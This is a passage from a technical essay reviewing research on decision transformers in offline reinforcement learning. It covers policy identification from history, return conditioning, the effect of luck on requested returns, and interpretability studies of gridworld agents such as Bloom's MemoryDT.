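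*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) classes the copycat problem as shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on the easiest cue that works in training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) still describes the problem as a significant challenge. One remedy it cites is hiding a vehicle's past positions in half of the training examples.

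If the network copies, a longer history should lower the prediction error but worsen the behaviour. The reverse happened on Atari, so copying alone can't explain those scores. It could explain the flat results on D4RL, however. If a longer history helps the network identify the policy but also makes it copy more, the two effects might cancel, and neither could be detected from the score.

Copying and identification also differ in how much older evidence should matter. A copier should use only the last action or two. If the policies are memoryless, the ideal predictor gives a mistake 20 steps ago as much weight as one just now, provided both are in the window.

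Bhargava and colleagues suspect that performance declines at long context lengths because the network overfits to certain trajectories. A long series of exact states and actions is nearly unique, so a network could recognise the run it came from and recall what came next. It would then be identifying the run rather than the policy, and the gain from a longer history should disappear on new runs by the same agents, whereas knowledge of how an agent acts would carry over.

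Replay data make this distinction hard to draw, because each version of the learner may have produced only a few runs, or part of one. Separating the two explanations requires policies with many runs each, some of them kept out of training.

Bhargava and colleagues trained on four Atari samples of 500,000 steps each, drawn from all 50 successive portions of the learner's training history, portions 40 to 50, portions 45 to 50, and the last two portions. If a longer history helps by identifying the policy, the benefit should shrink as the range of policies narrows. Explanations based on hidden state or overfitting give no obvious reason to expect that. But the published curve for context length averages over all four samples, so it doesn't show whether the benefit shrinks.

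### Forgetting a bad start

If a network can infer from the history that it is imitating a poor player, removing the history might help it play better. Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023), in *Elastic Decision Transformer*, built a model that does roughly this, although their aim was to "stitch", or combine good parts of different recordings.

Their example has two recorded runs that meet in one state and then separate, one towards a high return and the other towards a low one. A network that sees how the run reached the meeting point will continue it as recorded, so a bad start leads to a bad end. A network that sees only the meeting point could take either path. The Elastic Decision Transformer therefore chooses its own window length before every action:

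1. For windows of 1, 3, 5 and more steps, up to a maximum, it estimates the highest return still achievable after that history.
2. It keeps the window with the highest estimate.
3. From that window it predicts a probability for each possible return R, then multiplies each probability by exp(10R), which favours high returns.
4. It predicts an action from the shortened history and the resulting return.

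The user doesn't have to request a return. To train the estimate in step 1, Wu and colleagues use expectile regression, which is least squares with unequal weights:

L(u) = |α − 1(u < 0)| u²

Here u is the recorded return minus the estimate, 1(u < 0) equals one when the estimate is too high and zero otherwise, and α is 0.99. The loss for an estimate that is too low is 99 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimates end up near the highest returns that followed similar histories.

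A longer history can get a higher estimate only because the estimates settle *near* the maximum return rather than exactly at it. Every continuation of a long history is also a continuation of its last few steps, so an exact maximum could never be higher for the longer history. The expectile can be higher because low returns among the possible continuations still pull it down a little. A good history rules out some of those low returns and raises the estimate, which favors keeping the longer history. After a bad history, the shorter one gets the higher estimate.

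The gains were largest on data from many policies. On the "medium-replay" sets, the score rose from the ordinary decision transformer's 61.9 to 89.0 for Hopper and from 43.3 to 74.8 for Walker, a two-legged robot. On the single-policy "medium" sets, the scores rose from 60.7 to 63.5 for Hopper and from 71.9 to 72.8 for Walker. We would expect this if a poor history keeps the network imitating a poor policy, since only the replay data contain much worse policies.

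Wu and colleagues also ran their model with fixed windows. Its total score over eight datasets was 484 with a 5-step window, 508 with a 20-step window and 570 with the variable window. So a short history isn't better in general, and the benefit comes from choosing when to drop earlier steps.

The fixed windows give a little more evidence on identification. Lengthening the window from 5 to 20 steps raised Walker's score by 20 points on medium-replay data but only 3 on medium data, as expected if the longer history helps identify the policy. None of the other three robots showed this pattern.

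After a series of mistakes, the ideal predictor predicts more of them. A network that worked this way would keep making mistakes because of its earlier ones, and shortening the history window would help it recover. The Elastic Decision Transformer fits this account well but doesn't establish it. The example with two crossing runs can be explained without policies, because a network that had memorised both recordings would fail in the same way, as would one that copied its own recent bad actions.

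The window lengths that the model chose also fit poorly with the policy account. If it shortened its history mainly to drop the influence of poor policies, it should do so more on replay data. But Wu and colleagues found that it tended to choose short windows on medium data, while its choices on medium-replay data were spread almost evenly. They attribute this to how often trajectories overlap. Trajectories from a single policy, as in the medium data, pass through similar states and offer many chances to switch from one to another, while the different policies in the replay data tend to visit different states. This explanation seems reasonable to me, and it doesn't require the network to infer which policy produced a trajectory.

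### Swapping the histories

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. The researcher would write the policies, so their action probabilities are known exactly, and train a network on a mix of their trajectories. The researcher would then keep the current state fixed, replace a history from one policy with a history from another, and check whether the predicted action changes.

We can reuse the careful agent and the noisy agent from the previous section, with the same shares of the recordings. Suppose the environment shows its full state at each step, and the order of the states doesn't depend on what the agent does. Two histories can then contain the same states and differ only in the actions, so the states give no clue about which agent produced the history. Leaving out the return-to-go is simplest, because a requested return is itself evidence about the agent.

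Suppose the network receives two five-step histories with the same current state and previous action. All five actions are right in the first history, while in the second, two of the first four are wrong and the last is right. The ideal predictor gives the right next action a probability of 0.84 after the first history and 0.63 after the second.

Each rival predicts something different:

- If history only supplied hidden state, the swap would change nothing, because the state is complete.
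- If the network copied the previous action, the swap would again change nothing, because that action is the same.
- If history only made training easier, the network could ignore it at run time, and the two forecasts would agree.
- If the network had memorised recordings, the forecasts might differ on histories from the training data, but they should not follow the ideal values on newly generated ones.

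A difference in the right direction would not be quite enough to show that the network identifies the policy, because it might have learned a crude rule such as "expect more mistakes after a mistake". The experimenter should therefore vary the number and position of the mistakes and compare each forecast with the ideal one. A network that matches the ideal forecasts across many fresh histories behaves as identification requires. Finding out whether it represents the agent internally would still require a separate test on its activations.

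The experiment also needs a control with only one policy. The researcher can train an identical network on recordings of a single agent that takes the right action 70 per cent of the time. These recordings contain right and wrong actions in the same overall proportions as the mixture, but past mistakes don't help predict future ones. If this network's forecast also falls from 0.84 to 0.63 after the swap, something other than identification is producing the effect.

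## How does the requested return select an agent?

The return-to-go, like the history, could show a decision transformer which agent is acting. In training, it depends on how the run ended, so it is evidence of who was playing. A high return-to-go makes a skilled agent more likely, even before the network has seen any moves. When a user chooses the number instead, the network should still respond as if the run were going to produce that return.

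### The return as evidence about the policy

The ideal predictor can apply Bayes' rule once more. If R is the return-to-go at the current step, then

p(π | h, R) ∝ p(π | h) p(R | π, sₜ)

The first factor is the posterior given the history alone. The second is the probability that policy π earns the return R from the current state.

Suppose the careful agent supplied one third of the recordings and succeeds in 95 per cent of runs, while the noisy agent supplied the other two thirds and succeeds in 40 per cent. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. At the start of a run, a request for success gives the careful agent a weight of 1/3 × 0.95 = 0.317 and the noisy agent 2/3 × 0.40 = 0.267, so the careful agent's probability is 0.54. A request for failure gives the careful agent a weight of 0.017 and the noisy agent 0.400, so the careful agent's probability falls to 0.04.

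Requesting failure reveals more about the agent than requesting success. Success multiplies the odds on the careful agent by only 2.4, because the noisy agent also succeeds fairly often. Failure divides those odds by 12, because the careful agent hardly ever fails. A user who requests failure will therefore almost certainly get the noisy agent, while a user who requests the best possible result gets a nearly even mixture of the two.

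The return also changes the forecast within each policy:

p(a | h, R) = Σ_π p(π | h, R) π(a | sₜ) p(R | π, sₜ, a) / p(R | π, sₜ)

The fraction at the end is greater than one for actions after which π earns R more often than it usually does. If a single policy produced all the data, the posterior stays fixed, and the requested return changes the action probabilities only through this fraction. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the resulting formula for return-conditioned learning in general, where the return reweights the recorded behaviour. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula with several returns at once, so that the user can set a target for each.

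A requested return can shift the model toward the policies that tend to earn it, or toward the actions that tended to precede it, whichever policy took them.

Chen and colleagues' Key-to-Door experiment isolates the second effect. The agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door, and reaching the door earns a reward only if the agent picked up the key. Chen and colleagues generated all the training runs with random actions, which succeed 3.1 per cent of the time. After training on 10,000 of these runs, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for plain behaviour cloning. The network can't have selected a skilled agent, because none appears in the data, so good play after a high request is not evidence that the network identified a policy.

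### How closely results follow requests

Chen and colleagues also varied the requested return over a wide range and recorded the return the network achieved. The two were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in Pong and for two of the simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, the network could also respond to requested returns above the best in its training data.

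The robot results come from medium-replay data, which contain play at many skill levels. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test and found that the decision transformer followed the requested return less closely on the medium and medium-expert sets, which contain little bad play. We should expect this, because a request for a low return has little to select if no recorded agent earned one.

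To test whether the network was just imitating the best part of its data, Chen and colleagues compared it with percentile behaviour cloning. This method ranks the recordings by return, keeps the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent of time steps, and imitates only those.

| Robot and data | Clone everything | Clone best 40% | Clone best 25% | Clone best 10% | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
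| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.1 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 63.9 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Walker, medium | 77.3 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4.3 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.8 | 36.6 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 27.6 | 31.0 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 82.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 36.9 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 66.6 |

On the medium data, which come from one policy, filtering by return makes almost no difference. On the replay data, which come from many, keeping the best tenth adds between 33 and 43 points. This suggests that a high return picks out better policies there, and not just luckier runs of the same policy. The decision transformer's scores are mostly close to those of the best filter, so it may be doing something similar. (On a fourth task, in which an arm reaches for a target, it scored only 18.0 on replay data, against 33.1 for cloning the best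 tenth.)

The decision transformer can't simply be cloning the best trajectories, because on Atari that worked worse than cloning all of them. In Breakout, cloning the best tenth scored 28.5, about a fifth of the score for cloning everything and a tenth of the decision transformer's. The Atari datasets are small, so a tenth of one is very little to learn from. Chen and colleagues conclude that their network uses all the trajectories to generalize better, even those whose returns differ from the one requested. Brandfonbrener and colleagues add that poor trajectories still contain information about how the environment works, but that the network has to learn a more complicated function to use them.

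### When a high return marks luck

Suppose arm A of a gambling machine pays 1 nine times out of ten and arm B pays 1 once in ten. The recorded player pulled A in 10 per cent of its turns and B in the rest. Wins from A and wins from B then each make up 9 per cent of the recorded turns (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1). A network that has learned these proportions will respond to a request for 1 by pulling each arm half the time. It will win 50 per cent of its turns, which is more than the recorded player's 18 per cent but far less than the 90 per cent it would win by always pulling A.

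Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a general form of this example and point out that requesting a different return doesn't fix the problem. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting 0 would lead the network to pull B almost every time.

Identifying the policy wouldn't help either. Suppose one player always pulls A and produced a tenth of the recordings, while another always pulls B and produced the rest. A request for a win then gives each player a probability of one half. This is correct, because each produced half the recorded wins, but acting on it wins only half the time. The ideal predictor weights the players by their share of past wins, when the user wants the player most likely to win next time.

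When Wang and colleagues trained a decision transformer on 10,000 pulls of such a machine, it did settle on suboptimal play. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a version in *You Can't Count on Luck* with three actions, each equally common in the data. One action always earns 1, and another earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. A network asked for a return of 1 takes the safe action two thirds of the time and the gamble one third of the time, for an average of −0.17. More data doesn't change this, because the network already predicts the recorded actions correctly.

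Paster and colleagues prove when a request is safe from this problem. With unlimited data, a network can reliably achieve an outcome if and only if knowing the outcome would not change the probabilities of the environment's next state:

p(sₜ | past states and actions) = p(sₜ | past states and actions, outcome)

Gambling breaks this condition, because among the recorded winners the gamble always paid off.

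Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a limit on the damage. They consider runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, in an environment that departs from a fixed course with probability at most ε at each step. If at least a share α of the recorded runs from each starting state earned the requested return, a network with unlimited data falls short of the request by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

In a deterministic environment ε is zero, so the network achieves any return that occurs in the data. The limit is looser for rare returns because, when there are few successes, luck can account for a large share of them. Atari games and simulated robots are close to deterministic, as Paster and colleagues note, so Chen and colleagues' good results on them are limited evidence about this problem.

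### Replacing the return with an average

Paster and colleagues' remedy is a method called ESPER, which comes close to identifying policies explicitly:

1. One network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalizes those that help to predict the environment's next state.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster.
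3. A decision transformer then trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

They remark that we can think of each cluster as the output of a distinct policy in the same environment. In the earlier example, a perfect clustering would label every run by the careful agent 0.95 and every run by the noisy agent 0.40, however the run turned out. A request for 0.95 would then select the careful agent with certainty, whereas a request for success selected it with probability 0.54.

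The ESPER paper tests its method on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, using recordings from a random player and an expert. The averages that ESPER learned matched the two players' performance levels. Its best win rate was 81 per cent, against 57 per cent for the ordinary decision transformer, which did not improve when its data increased from 250,000 to 5 million steps.

The failure on 2048 may be partly due to implementation. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* took its data from the same experiments, and its ordinary decision transformer scored 0.93. That model always takes the most probable action instead of sampling. Under this rule, a model would choose the safe action every time in Paster and colleagues' gamble, but the rule would not solve the two-armed example, where the forecast is evenly split.

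Wang and colleagues instead handle luck by adding a critic, a second network that predicts the mean and spread of the returns that follow an action. They penalize the decision transformer when the expected return of its chosen action differs from the target, and they weight shortfalls and excesses differently. This version played the two-armed machine almost optimally. It also followed requested returns more closely on the robot data, and it scored a total of 741.5 on nine datasets, compared with 699.2 for their ordinary decision transformer.

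The critic averages over many futures, so one lucky run has less influence. Control through the return can therefore improve even if the critic doesn't explicitly identify which policies produced the data. Its input does include the history, though, which it could use to distinguish them.

### Predicting a return before requesting one

In all these experiments, someone has to choose the target return. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network to play 41 Atari games and had it generate the target itself. Each step of their sequence contains the observation, return-to-go, action and reward, in that order. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) points out that the original decision transformer does not use the immediate reward.

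Because the return now follows the observation, the network can learn to predict it. For an ideal predictor, this forecast already includes what the history suggests about the agent:

p(R | h) = Σ_π p(π | h) p(R | π, sₜ)

Sampling from this forecast would reproduce the average quality of the recorded play. Lee and colleagues therefore tilt it towards expert returns before they sample:

p(R | expert, h) ∝ p(R | h) exp[10 (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)]

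The returns range from −20 to 100, so the tilt toward high returns multiplies a return's weight by about 2.7 for every 12-point increase. If the network assigns a return of 10 a probability 50 times that of a return of 34, the tilt reduces this ratio to about 7. The program samples a return from the tilted forecast, the network predicts an action for that return, and the process repeats at the next step. The tilt makes high returns more likely, but a return that the network predicts with near-zero probability usually remains very unlikely.

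With this procedure, the network beat a behaviour-cloning transformer in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues also trained smaller networks on only the best tenth of the trajectories. Training on this subset improved behaviour cloning, but the decision transformer did better when trained on all the trajectories, and it then also beat the filtered cloning model. These results used billions of steps of data and agree with the earlier Atari results.

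The network receives only four frames of the game, which is little history for identifying the player that produced them. Much of its improvement over behavioural cloning therefore probably comes from conditioning on the return.

### The latest return is enough

The earlier returns-to-go in a decision transformer's window add only past rewards to the current one, because the difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward earned between them:

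R̂ₜ₋₁ − R̂ₜ = rₜ₋₁

This is why the decoupling paper calls the earlier returns redundant, provided that past rewards give no information about the environment beyond what the observations and actions give. The earlier returns are also redundant for identifying the policy if the reward depends only on the state and the action. The reward then has the same probability under every policy and cancels from the posterior, as the transition probabilities did.

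The paper tested the redundancy directly by blocking the network's access to every return except the latest. Scores on nine robot datasets changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, so the earlier returns evidently contributed almost nothing.

The full redesign did much better, gaining 0.5 to 31.1 points, so most of its advantage must come from something other than removing old returns. In the redesign, the latest return bypasses the transformer and is used to rescale and shift the transformer's final activations before the network predicts an action. This resembles the formula for the posterior, in which the evidence from the history and the evidence from the return are separate factors. But the experiments measured scores, and they don't show that either part of the network represents a policy. According to the paper, past returns can also help when rewards reveal something that the observations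 hide.

### A poor history and a high request

The agent's actions and the requested return can favour different agents. Suppose the agent begins with two mistakes, and that from that point the careful agent would still succeed 95 per cent of the time and the noisy agent 40 per cent. With the action probabilities from the earlier example, the two mistakes reduce the careful agent's probability from 33 to 3 per cent. A request for success raises it only to 7 per cent, so the ideal predictor still treats the trajectory as probably coming from a noisy agent that will succeed by luck.

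A more demanding request can outweigh the history. If the noisy agent earned the requested return only once in a thousand attempts, and the careful agent still earned it 95 per cent of the time, the careful agent would have a probability of 97 per cent after the same two mistakes. The effect depends on how much more likely one agent is than the other to earn that return, not on how high the return is.

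A request can become impossible to meet partway through an episode. On the small board from the first section, suppose the user requests −4 from the bottom-left corner and the network wastes two moves by going up and back down. The program has subtracted two rewards of −1, so the return-to-go is now −2, but the goal is still four moves away and no agent could earn −2. Every policy therefore gets a weight of zero, the formula is undefined, and the network's training does not determine what it will do. Lee and colleagues' procedure is less likely to have this problem because it draws a new return at every step.

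Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested a similar conflict with a point moving around a walled plane. Some recorded runs started in the usual area and went up without reaching the goal. Others started on the left and reached the goal. To get from the usual start to the goal, a network had to follow the first kind of run and then switch to the second.

A network without history did this almost as well as the conventional methods, but the decision transformer failed completely. Brandfonbrener and colleagues requested returns from 0 to 300, and it went to the top of the plane every time, as every recorded run from the same starting point had done.

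A network would behave this way if it had identified the upward-moving agent from the history and ignored the requested return. But memorised recordings would also explain the result, as they would for the Elastic Decision Transformer's crossing runs. No run from that start reached the goal, so the training data never paired that history with a high return. The experiment therefore shows that the history can override the requested return, but not how much each affects a decision transformer's actions when its data contain both good and bad runs that begin the same way.

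## What has been found inside gridworld decision transformers?

Game scores don't measure how a network chooses its moves. The most direct attempt to study how an agent simulator works internally is Joseph Bloom's work from 2023. He trained two decision transformers, small enough to analyze in detail, on games played on a grid of squares. The first saw only one time step, so it had no history from which to identify a policy, while the second saw nine time steps.

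### Three behaviours in one layer

In the first game, an agent has to reach a green square while obstacles move about at random. Reaching the square earns up to 1, with less for a slower run. Hitting a wall or an obstacle earns −1 and ends the run, and running out of time earns 0. Bloom trained decision transformers on trajectories he had saved while training a conventional learner. The transformers had up to two layers and windows of one, three or nine time steps. The one that most reliably did well had a single layer, two attention heads and a window of one step.

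This model behaved differently at three requested returns:

| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Doesn't avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

The return clearly switches behaviours on and off, but it may not be selecting an agent. The learner earned its reward by reaching the goal, so it probably never had a policy of avoiding the goal during training. Its failed runs ended somewhere else. A network conditioned on a return of −1 should still predict moves away from the goal, because a move into the goal never led to that return.

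Bloom removed parts of the network one at a time, replacing each part's output with its average, to find out which parts produce which behaviour. Without attention head 0, the model entered the goal from above when he requested a return of −1. Without head 1, it walked into obstacles when he requested 0.9. Without the feed-forward layer, it approached the goal from the left when he requested −1.

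Bloom also worked out roughly how Head 1 avoids obstacles. The requested return can affect the prediction only if an attention head carries it to the position of the current state. When the square ahead is empty, Head 1 can attend to the return, and a high return pushes the prediction towards moving forward. When an object is in the way, the head attends to the state instead, which removes the push from the return, and the object counts against moving forward. This rule uses the return and the square ahead, and works without any representation of who is acting.

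Some of the behaviour came from a flaw in the input. Bloom had fed in each object's code number as an ordinary quantity, 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, so to the network an obstacle was three quarters of a goal. Early versions avoided both. Walls had a high colour code, which pushed strongly against moving forward before the return had any influence. That may be why the model hit obstacles but not walls at −1, although a wall would have earned −1 just as well. Going by behaviour alone, we might have credited the model with imitating an agent that was careful about walls and careless about obstacles. (Bloom later saw mostly similar results with a better encoding, so the flaw can't explain everything.)

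The model achieved the requested return when it was −1, 0 or close to 1, but a request for 0.3 produced a return closer to 0.8, which was much more common in the data. Bloom presented the whole analysis as a proof of concept, not as rigorous evidence.

### The same agent at two temperatures

The second model, MemoryDT, plays a game that requires memory. The agent starts next to a ball or a key and walks down a corridor. At the far end there is a ball on one side and a key on the other, and the agent earns a reward for going to the one that matches the first object. By then the first object is out of view, so a network that saw only the current step couldn't tell which way to turn.

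For the training data, as Bloom explains in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, he first trained a recurrent network until it solved the game reliably. He then recorded 24,000 episodes of its play, one third at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. Temperature sets how random the choices are. If the network gives action a the probability p(a), then at temperature T the agent takes it with probability

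p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities as they were, and higher temperatures even them out. The game has seven actions. If the network gives one of them 94 per cent and the other six 1 per cent each, then at temperature 5 the favourite falls to 29 per cent and the others rise to 12 per cent each. The recordings therefore come from two policies with the same preferences and different amounts of noise, much like the careful and noisy agents of the earlier example.

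MemoryDT has three layers with eight attention heads each. Bloom studied it through an app that shows the model's action probabilities while a person chooses the moves, so he could put it in situations it would not have reached by itself.

When the model acts on its own with a high requested return, it follows what Bloom calls a set routine. It walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the matching object and moves forward, with high confidence at almost every step. If the requested return is 0, its most probable actions lead to the wrong object.

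The exception is when the first object is a key, the matching key is on the left and the requested return is about 0.9. At the end of the corridor, the model then doesn't strongly favour any one action. If the user keeps choosing its most probable action, it turns right twice, which brings the first object back into view, then right once more, which leaves it facing the matching key, and it collects the reward. The model doesn't seem to lack the information it needs to turn left, because with a requested return of 0 it turns right, towards the wrong object, with a probability of 88 per cent. It may have learned to look back from the original agent's recordings, which include this behaviour. Bloom planned to compare the two networks' action probabilities, which would help to settle this.

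The probabilities are also much more spread out when the requested return is 0, especially when the agent is off its routine. Some of the probability goes to actions that do nothing useful in this game, such as "drop" and "done", which never happens when the requested return is 0.9. As with the careful and noisy agents, a return of 0 is strong evidence for the noisier agent. Bloom calls this information leakage through the return. The leakage is imperfect because the noisier agent sometimes succeeds.

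### Does a detour bring out the noisier agent?

Bloom observed that when the user forced the model off its routine, it seemed to start simulating the temperature-5 agent, predicting more odd moves after a few had occurred. This is the closest thing in either study to policy identification from history.

We can roughly calculate what an ideal predictor would do by ignoring the requested return and assuming that the original agent always gives its favourite action a probability of 94 per cent, as above.

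| Actions seen so far | Probability of temperature 1 | Probability of the favourite action next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 51% |
| Four favourites | 98% | 93% |
| Four favourites, then one odd move | 82% | 82% |
| Four favourites, then two odd moves | 28% | 47% |

So Bloom's observation is in the expected direction. The first row also suggests that the requested return strongly affects the forecast. MemoryDT is already very confident about its first action, before it has any moves to condition on, although two thirds of the episodes came from the noisier agent. If the original agent was about as confident as I have assumed, a high requested return must be shifting the forecast towards temperature 1.

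But forcing a detour also changes the current state. At temperature 1 the original agent seldom left its route, so most recordings from squares off the route come from temperature 5. A network that ignored history would also make spread-out predictions there, because the current square alone shows which temperature probably produced the recording. The network may also have seen too few examples of such states to make a confident prediction.

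Holding the requested return fixed at 0.9 adds another complication, because no agent can still earn that much after a detour. Slower runs earn less, and a perfect run earns about 0.89. The return-to-go doesn't adjust for the detour, since the only reward comes at the end. MemoryDT hadn't learned how the return depends on the time taken, so 0.9 may work only as a signal for "success", in which case the unreachable request would matter less.

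Another of Bloom's observations is evidence against the model being an ideal predictor. After a turn at the end of the corridor, the model goes forward even if it had given the other turn a higher probability. If the requested return is high and the user has forced the wrong turn, going forward ends the run with no reward. A predictor that had learned what success requires should predict that the agent will turn back, and the noisy recordings included some such recoveries. Bloom doesn't say which returns he tried. But "after turning, go forward" would be a good rule for most of the recordings, and the model could follow it without using the return or the agent's identity.

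The swapped-history test from earlier would be fairly easy to run here. A left turn followed by a right turn returns the agent to the same view, so the experimenter could compare forecasts with and without the detour, allowing for the two extra steps. Bloom's original agent is a network whose probabilities can be computed at both temperatures, so the ideal forecast is available too. He reported no such comparison, and no probe for which temperature produced a trajectory. He called most of the analysis "model psychology". The analysis gives some support to the weakest reading of policy identification, which concerns behaviour, but doesn't test the other two.

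In one first-layer head, action positions attended to earlier actions. Bloom suspected that this might help the model work out which agent it was simulating, or lead to memorisation. The attention pattern alone can't show that the model infers the policy, because a network that copies its last move would need the earlier actions just as an ideal predictor would. A first test would have been to remove the head and check whether detours still changed the model's prediction.

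### A feature for the task

Bloom and Jay Bailey studied MemoryDT further in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), looking for the model's internal representation of the first object, which they call the instruction. Like the policy, the instruction is hidden when the agent has to choose.

MemoryDT represents each view as a sum of learned vectors, one for each item, such as "key at this position" or "green at that position". Bloom and Bailey took the vectors for keys and balls at the positions where the instruction can appear and found the direction along which these vectors vary most. This direction accounted for 60 per cent of the variation and separated keys from balls regardless of position, so it looked like a general feature for whether the instruction was a key or a ball.

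The researchers then used the feature to predict how to fool the model. If the instruction is a key, adding two balls as decoys to the first view, at other places where an instruction could appear, should make the model act as if the instruction were a ball. No training example contained such a view. They measured the change in the model's preference for left over right at the end of the corridor, scaled so that 1 equals the change from actually swapping the instruction. The two decoys together mostly scored between 0.8 and 0.9, with a best result of 0.92. Single decoys were less reliable. In one case, the same decoy scored 0.43 in one place and 0.03 in the other.

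Changing the feature directly, without adding any objects, had almost the same effect as the decoys. The decoys also worked on a second model with a slightly different architecture, trained on the same data. With one arrangement of the ball and key at the end of the corridor, reversing the feature didn't reverse the choice when the requested return was high. This appears to be the arrangement in which the model looks back.

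We have evidence that information about the instruction is present in the network and that the network acts on it. The strongest reading of policy identification requires the same kind of evidence about the policy. But the instruction feature describes the task. It encodes which object to go to, and it is the same whether the agent is at temperature 1 or temperature 5. Bloom and Bailey would have needed to find a direction that separates the two temperatures and makes the predictions sharper or more diffuse when they reverse it.

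Ehrlich and colleagues came close to this kind of test with their small artificial agents, whose exact rules they knew. When they partly replaced one belief with another, the forecast moved part of the way too, which is expected if the network computes with the belief rather than just memorising a response to each history.

Bloom and Bailey postponed studying the circuits that use the instruction feature and how MemoryDT responds to the requested return. The documentation for Bloom's software also lists plans to analyse a behavioural clone. A clone trained on the MemoryDT recordings would be useful for studying identification, because it would not be given a requested return and could get information about the temperature only from the trajectory.

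### Attention in larger models

Later researchers have mostly examined attention in models trained for standard benchmarks or more complicated games. In *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied decision transformers that start from the weights of the language model GPT-2. They removed each of the twelve first-layer heads separately and measured how much the predicted action changed. The three heads whose removal changed it most attend almost entirely to the latest input, and they call these Markov heads. These heads were already in GPT-2 and remained after retraining on robot data.

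This inheritance from GPT-2 helps when the agent can choose well from current information alone, but hurts when it also needs to use the past. On the medium data for Hopper, starting from GPT-2 raised the score from 67.4 to 77.9. In a large maze whose walls the agent can't see, it lengthened the average run from 195 steps to 257. Zhao and colleagues then let the network learn how much weight to give each head. In the maze, lengthening the window from 10 to 50 steps cut the weight on the Markov heads by more than half and shortened the average run from 236 steps to 203. On Hopper, the weight fell by only 13 per cent and the score barely changed.

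These networks can learn to use history when it is useful. But neither the maze nor the Hopper data required them to infer which policy was acting. In the maze, history is useful because it shows where the walls are, and a single policy produced the Hopper data.

Attention patterns alone are weak evidence about whether a decision transformer infers which policy produced a trajectory. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* describes attention in an ordinary decision transformer as scattered over the window when it would ideally concentrate on adjacent steps, but we would also expect scattered attention if the network were collecting evidence about a policy. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), most of the first layer's attention on replay data for a four-legged robot went to states and very little to returns. The return may therefore have little influence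 on the action, though an input that receives little attention can still have a large effect, and later layers may behave differently. *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (2025) statistically compares the internal representations of Elastic Decision Transformers trained with and without an added reward for exploration, so it addresses the effects of training rather than whether the model infers which agent is acting.

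The Minecraft-playing network VPT is a more natural place to look for policy identification, because it was first trained on 70,000 hours of video from human players. It was then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that VPT attends to the last few frames and to some key frames further back in its six-second memory. They suggest that the key frames help it track its progress through the task. Removing a single attention head changed its actions only when it was already uncertain. They studied how the network keeps to a long task and did not test whether it can tell one player from another.

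Their study also gives a reason to be careful with "model psychology", since behaviour seen in a few episodes may be rare. On one of their first tries, the network picked up the logs it needed for a crafting table, dropped them and went to look for trees. They needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again. Bloom's app is less exposed to this problem because it shows the probabilities themselves, but he still chose which situations to try.

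### Goals that can be read and changed

The later result closest to policy identification is about inferring an agent's goal. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a six-layer transformer on recordings of gridworld agents visiting coloured squares in a set order. The recordings include observations and actions but no returns or goal labels, so the network has to infer the current subgoal, one of four, from the agent's movements.

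A linear probe on the early layers identified the subgoal about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Around the middle of the network, this rose to about 50 per cent. The probe also gave the correct subgoal more probability as the run went on, as expected if the network is accumulating evidence. An agent's first few steps often fit several subgoals, so without the ideal posterior we can't tell how much of the available information the network had extracted.

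A probe result like this one doesn't always mean that changing the feature will change the model's behaviour as expected. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) mentions that earlier researchers had struggled to change a maze-solving network's behaviour through features they had found with linear probes. *STAGE* (2026) gives an example from OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. A probe could read the instruction's target from the model's activations, but in a preliminary test on 100 examples, replacing them with activations from an instruction naming a different target moved the action towards the new target only 37 per cent of the time.

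Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also intervened by freezing the network and training, for each subgoal, a small linear adjustment to its middle-layer activations. Switching these adjustments on in the right order made the network visit twelve squares in a sequence it had never seen, although its training tasks had only six. The adjustments worked best in the middle of the network, while the probe worked well from the middle to near the end, so the two may not be using the same representation.

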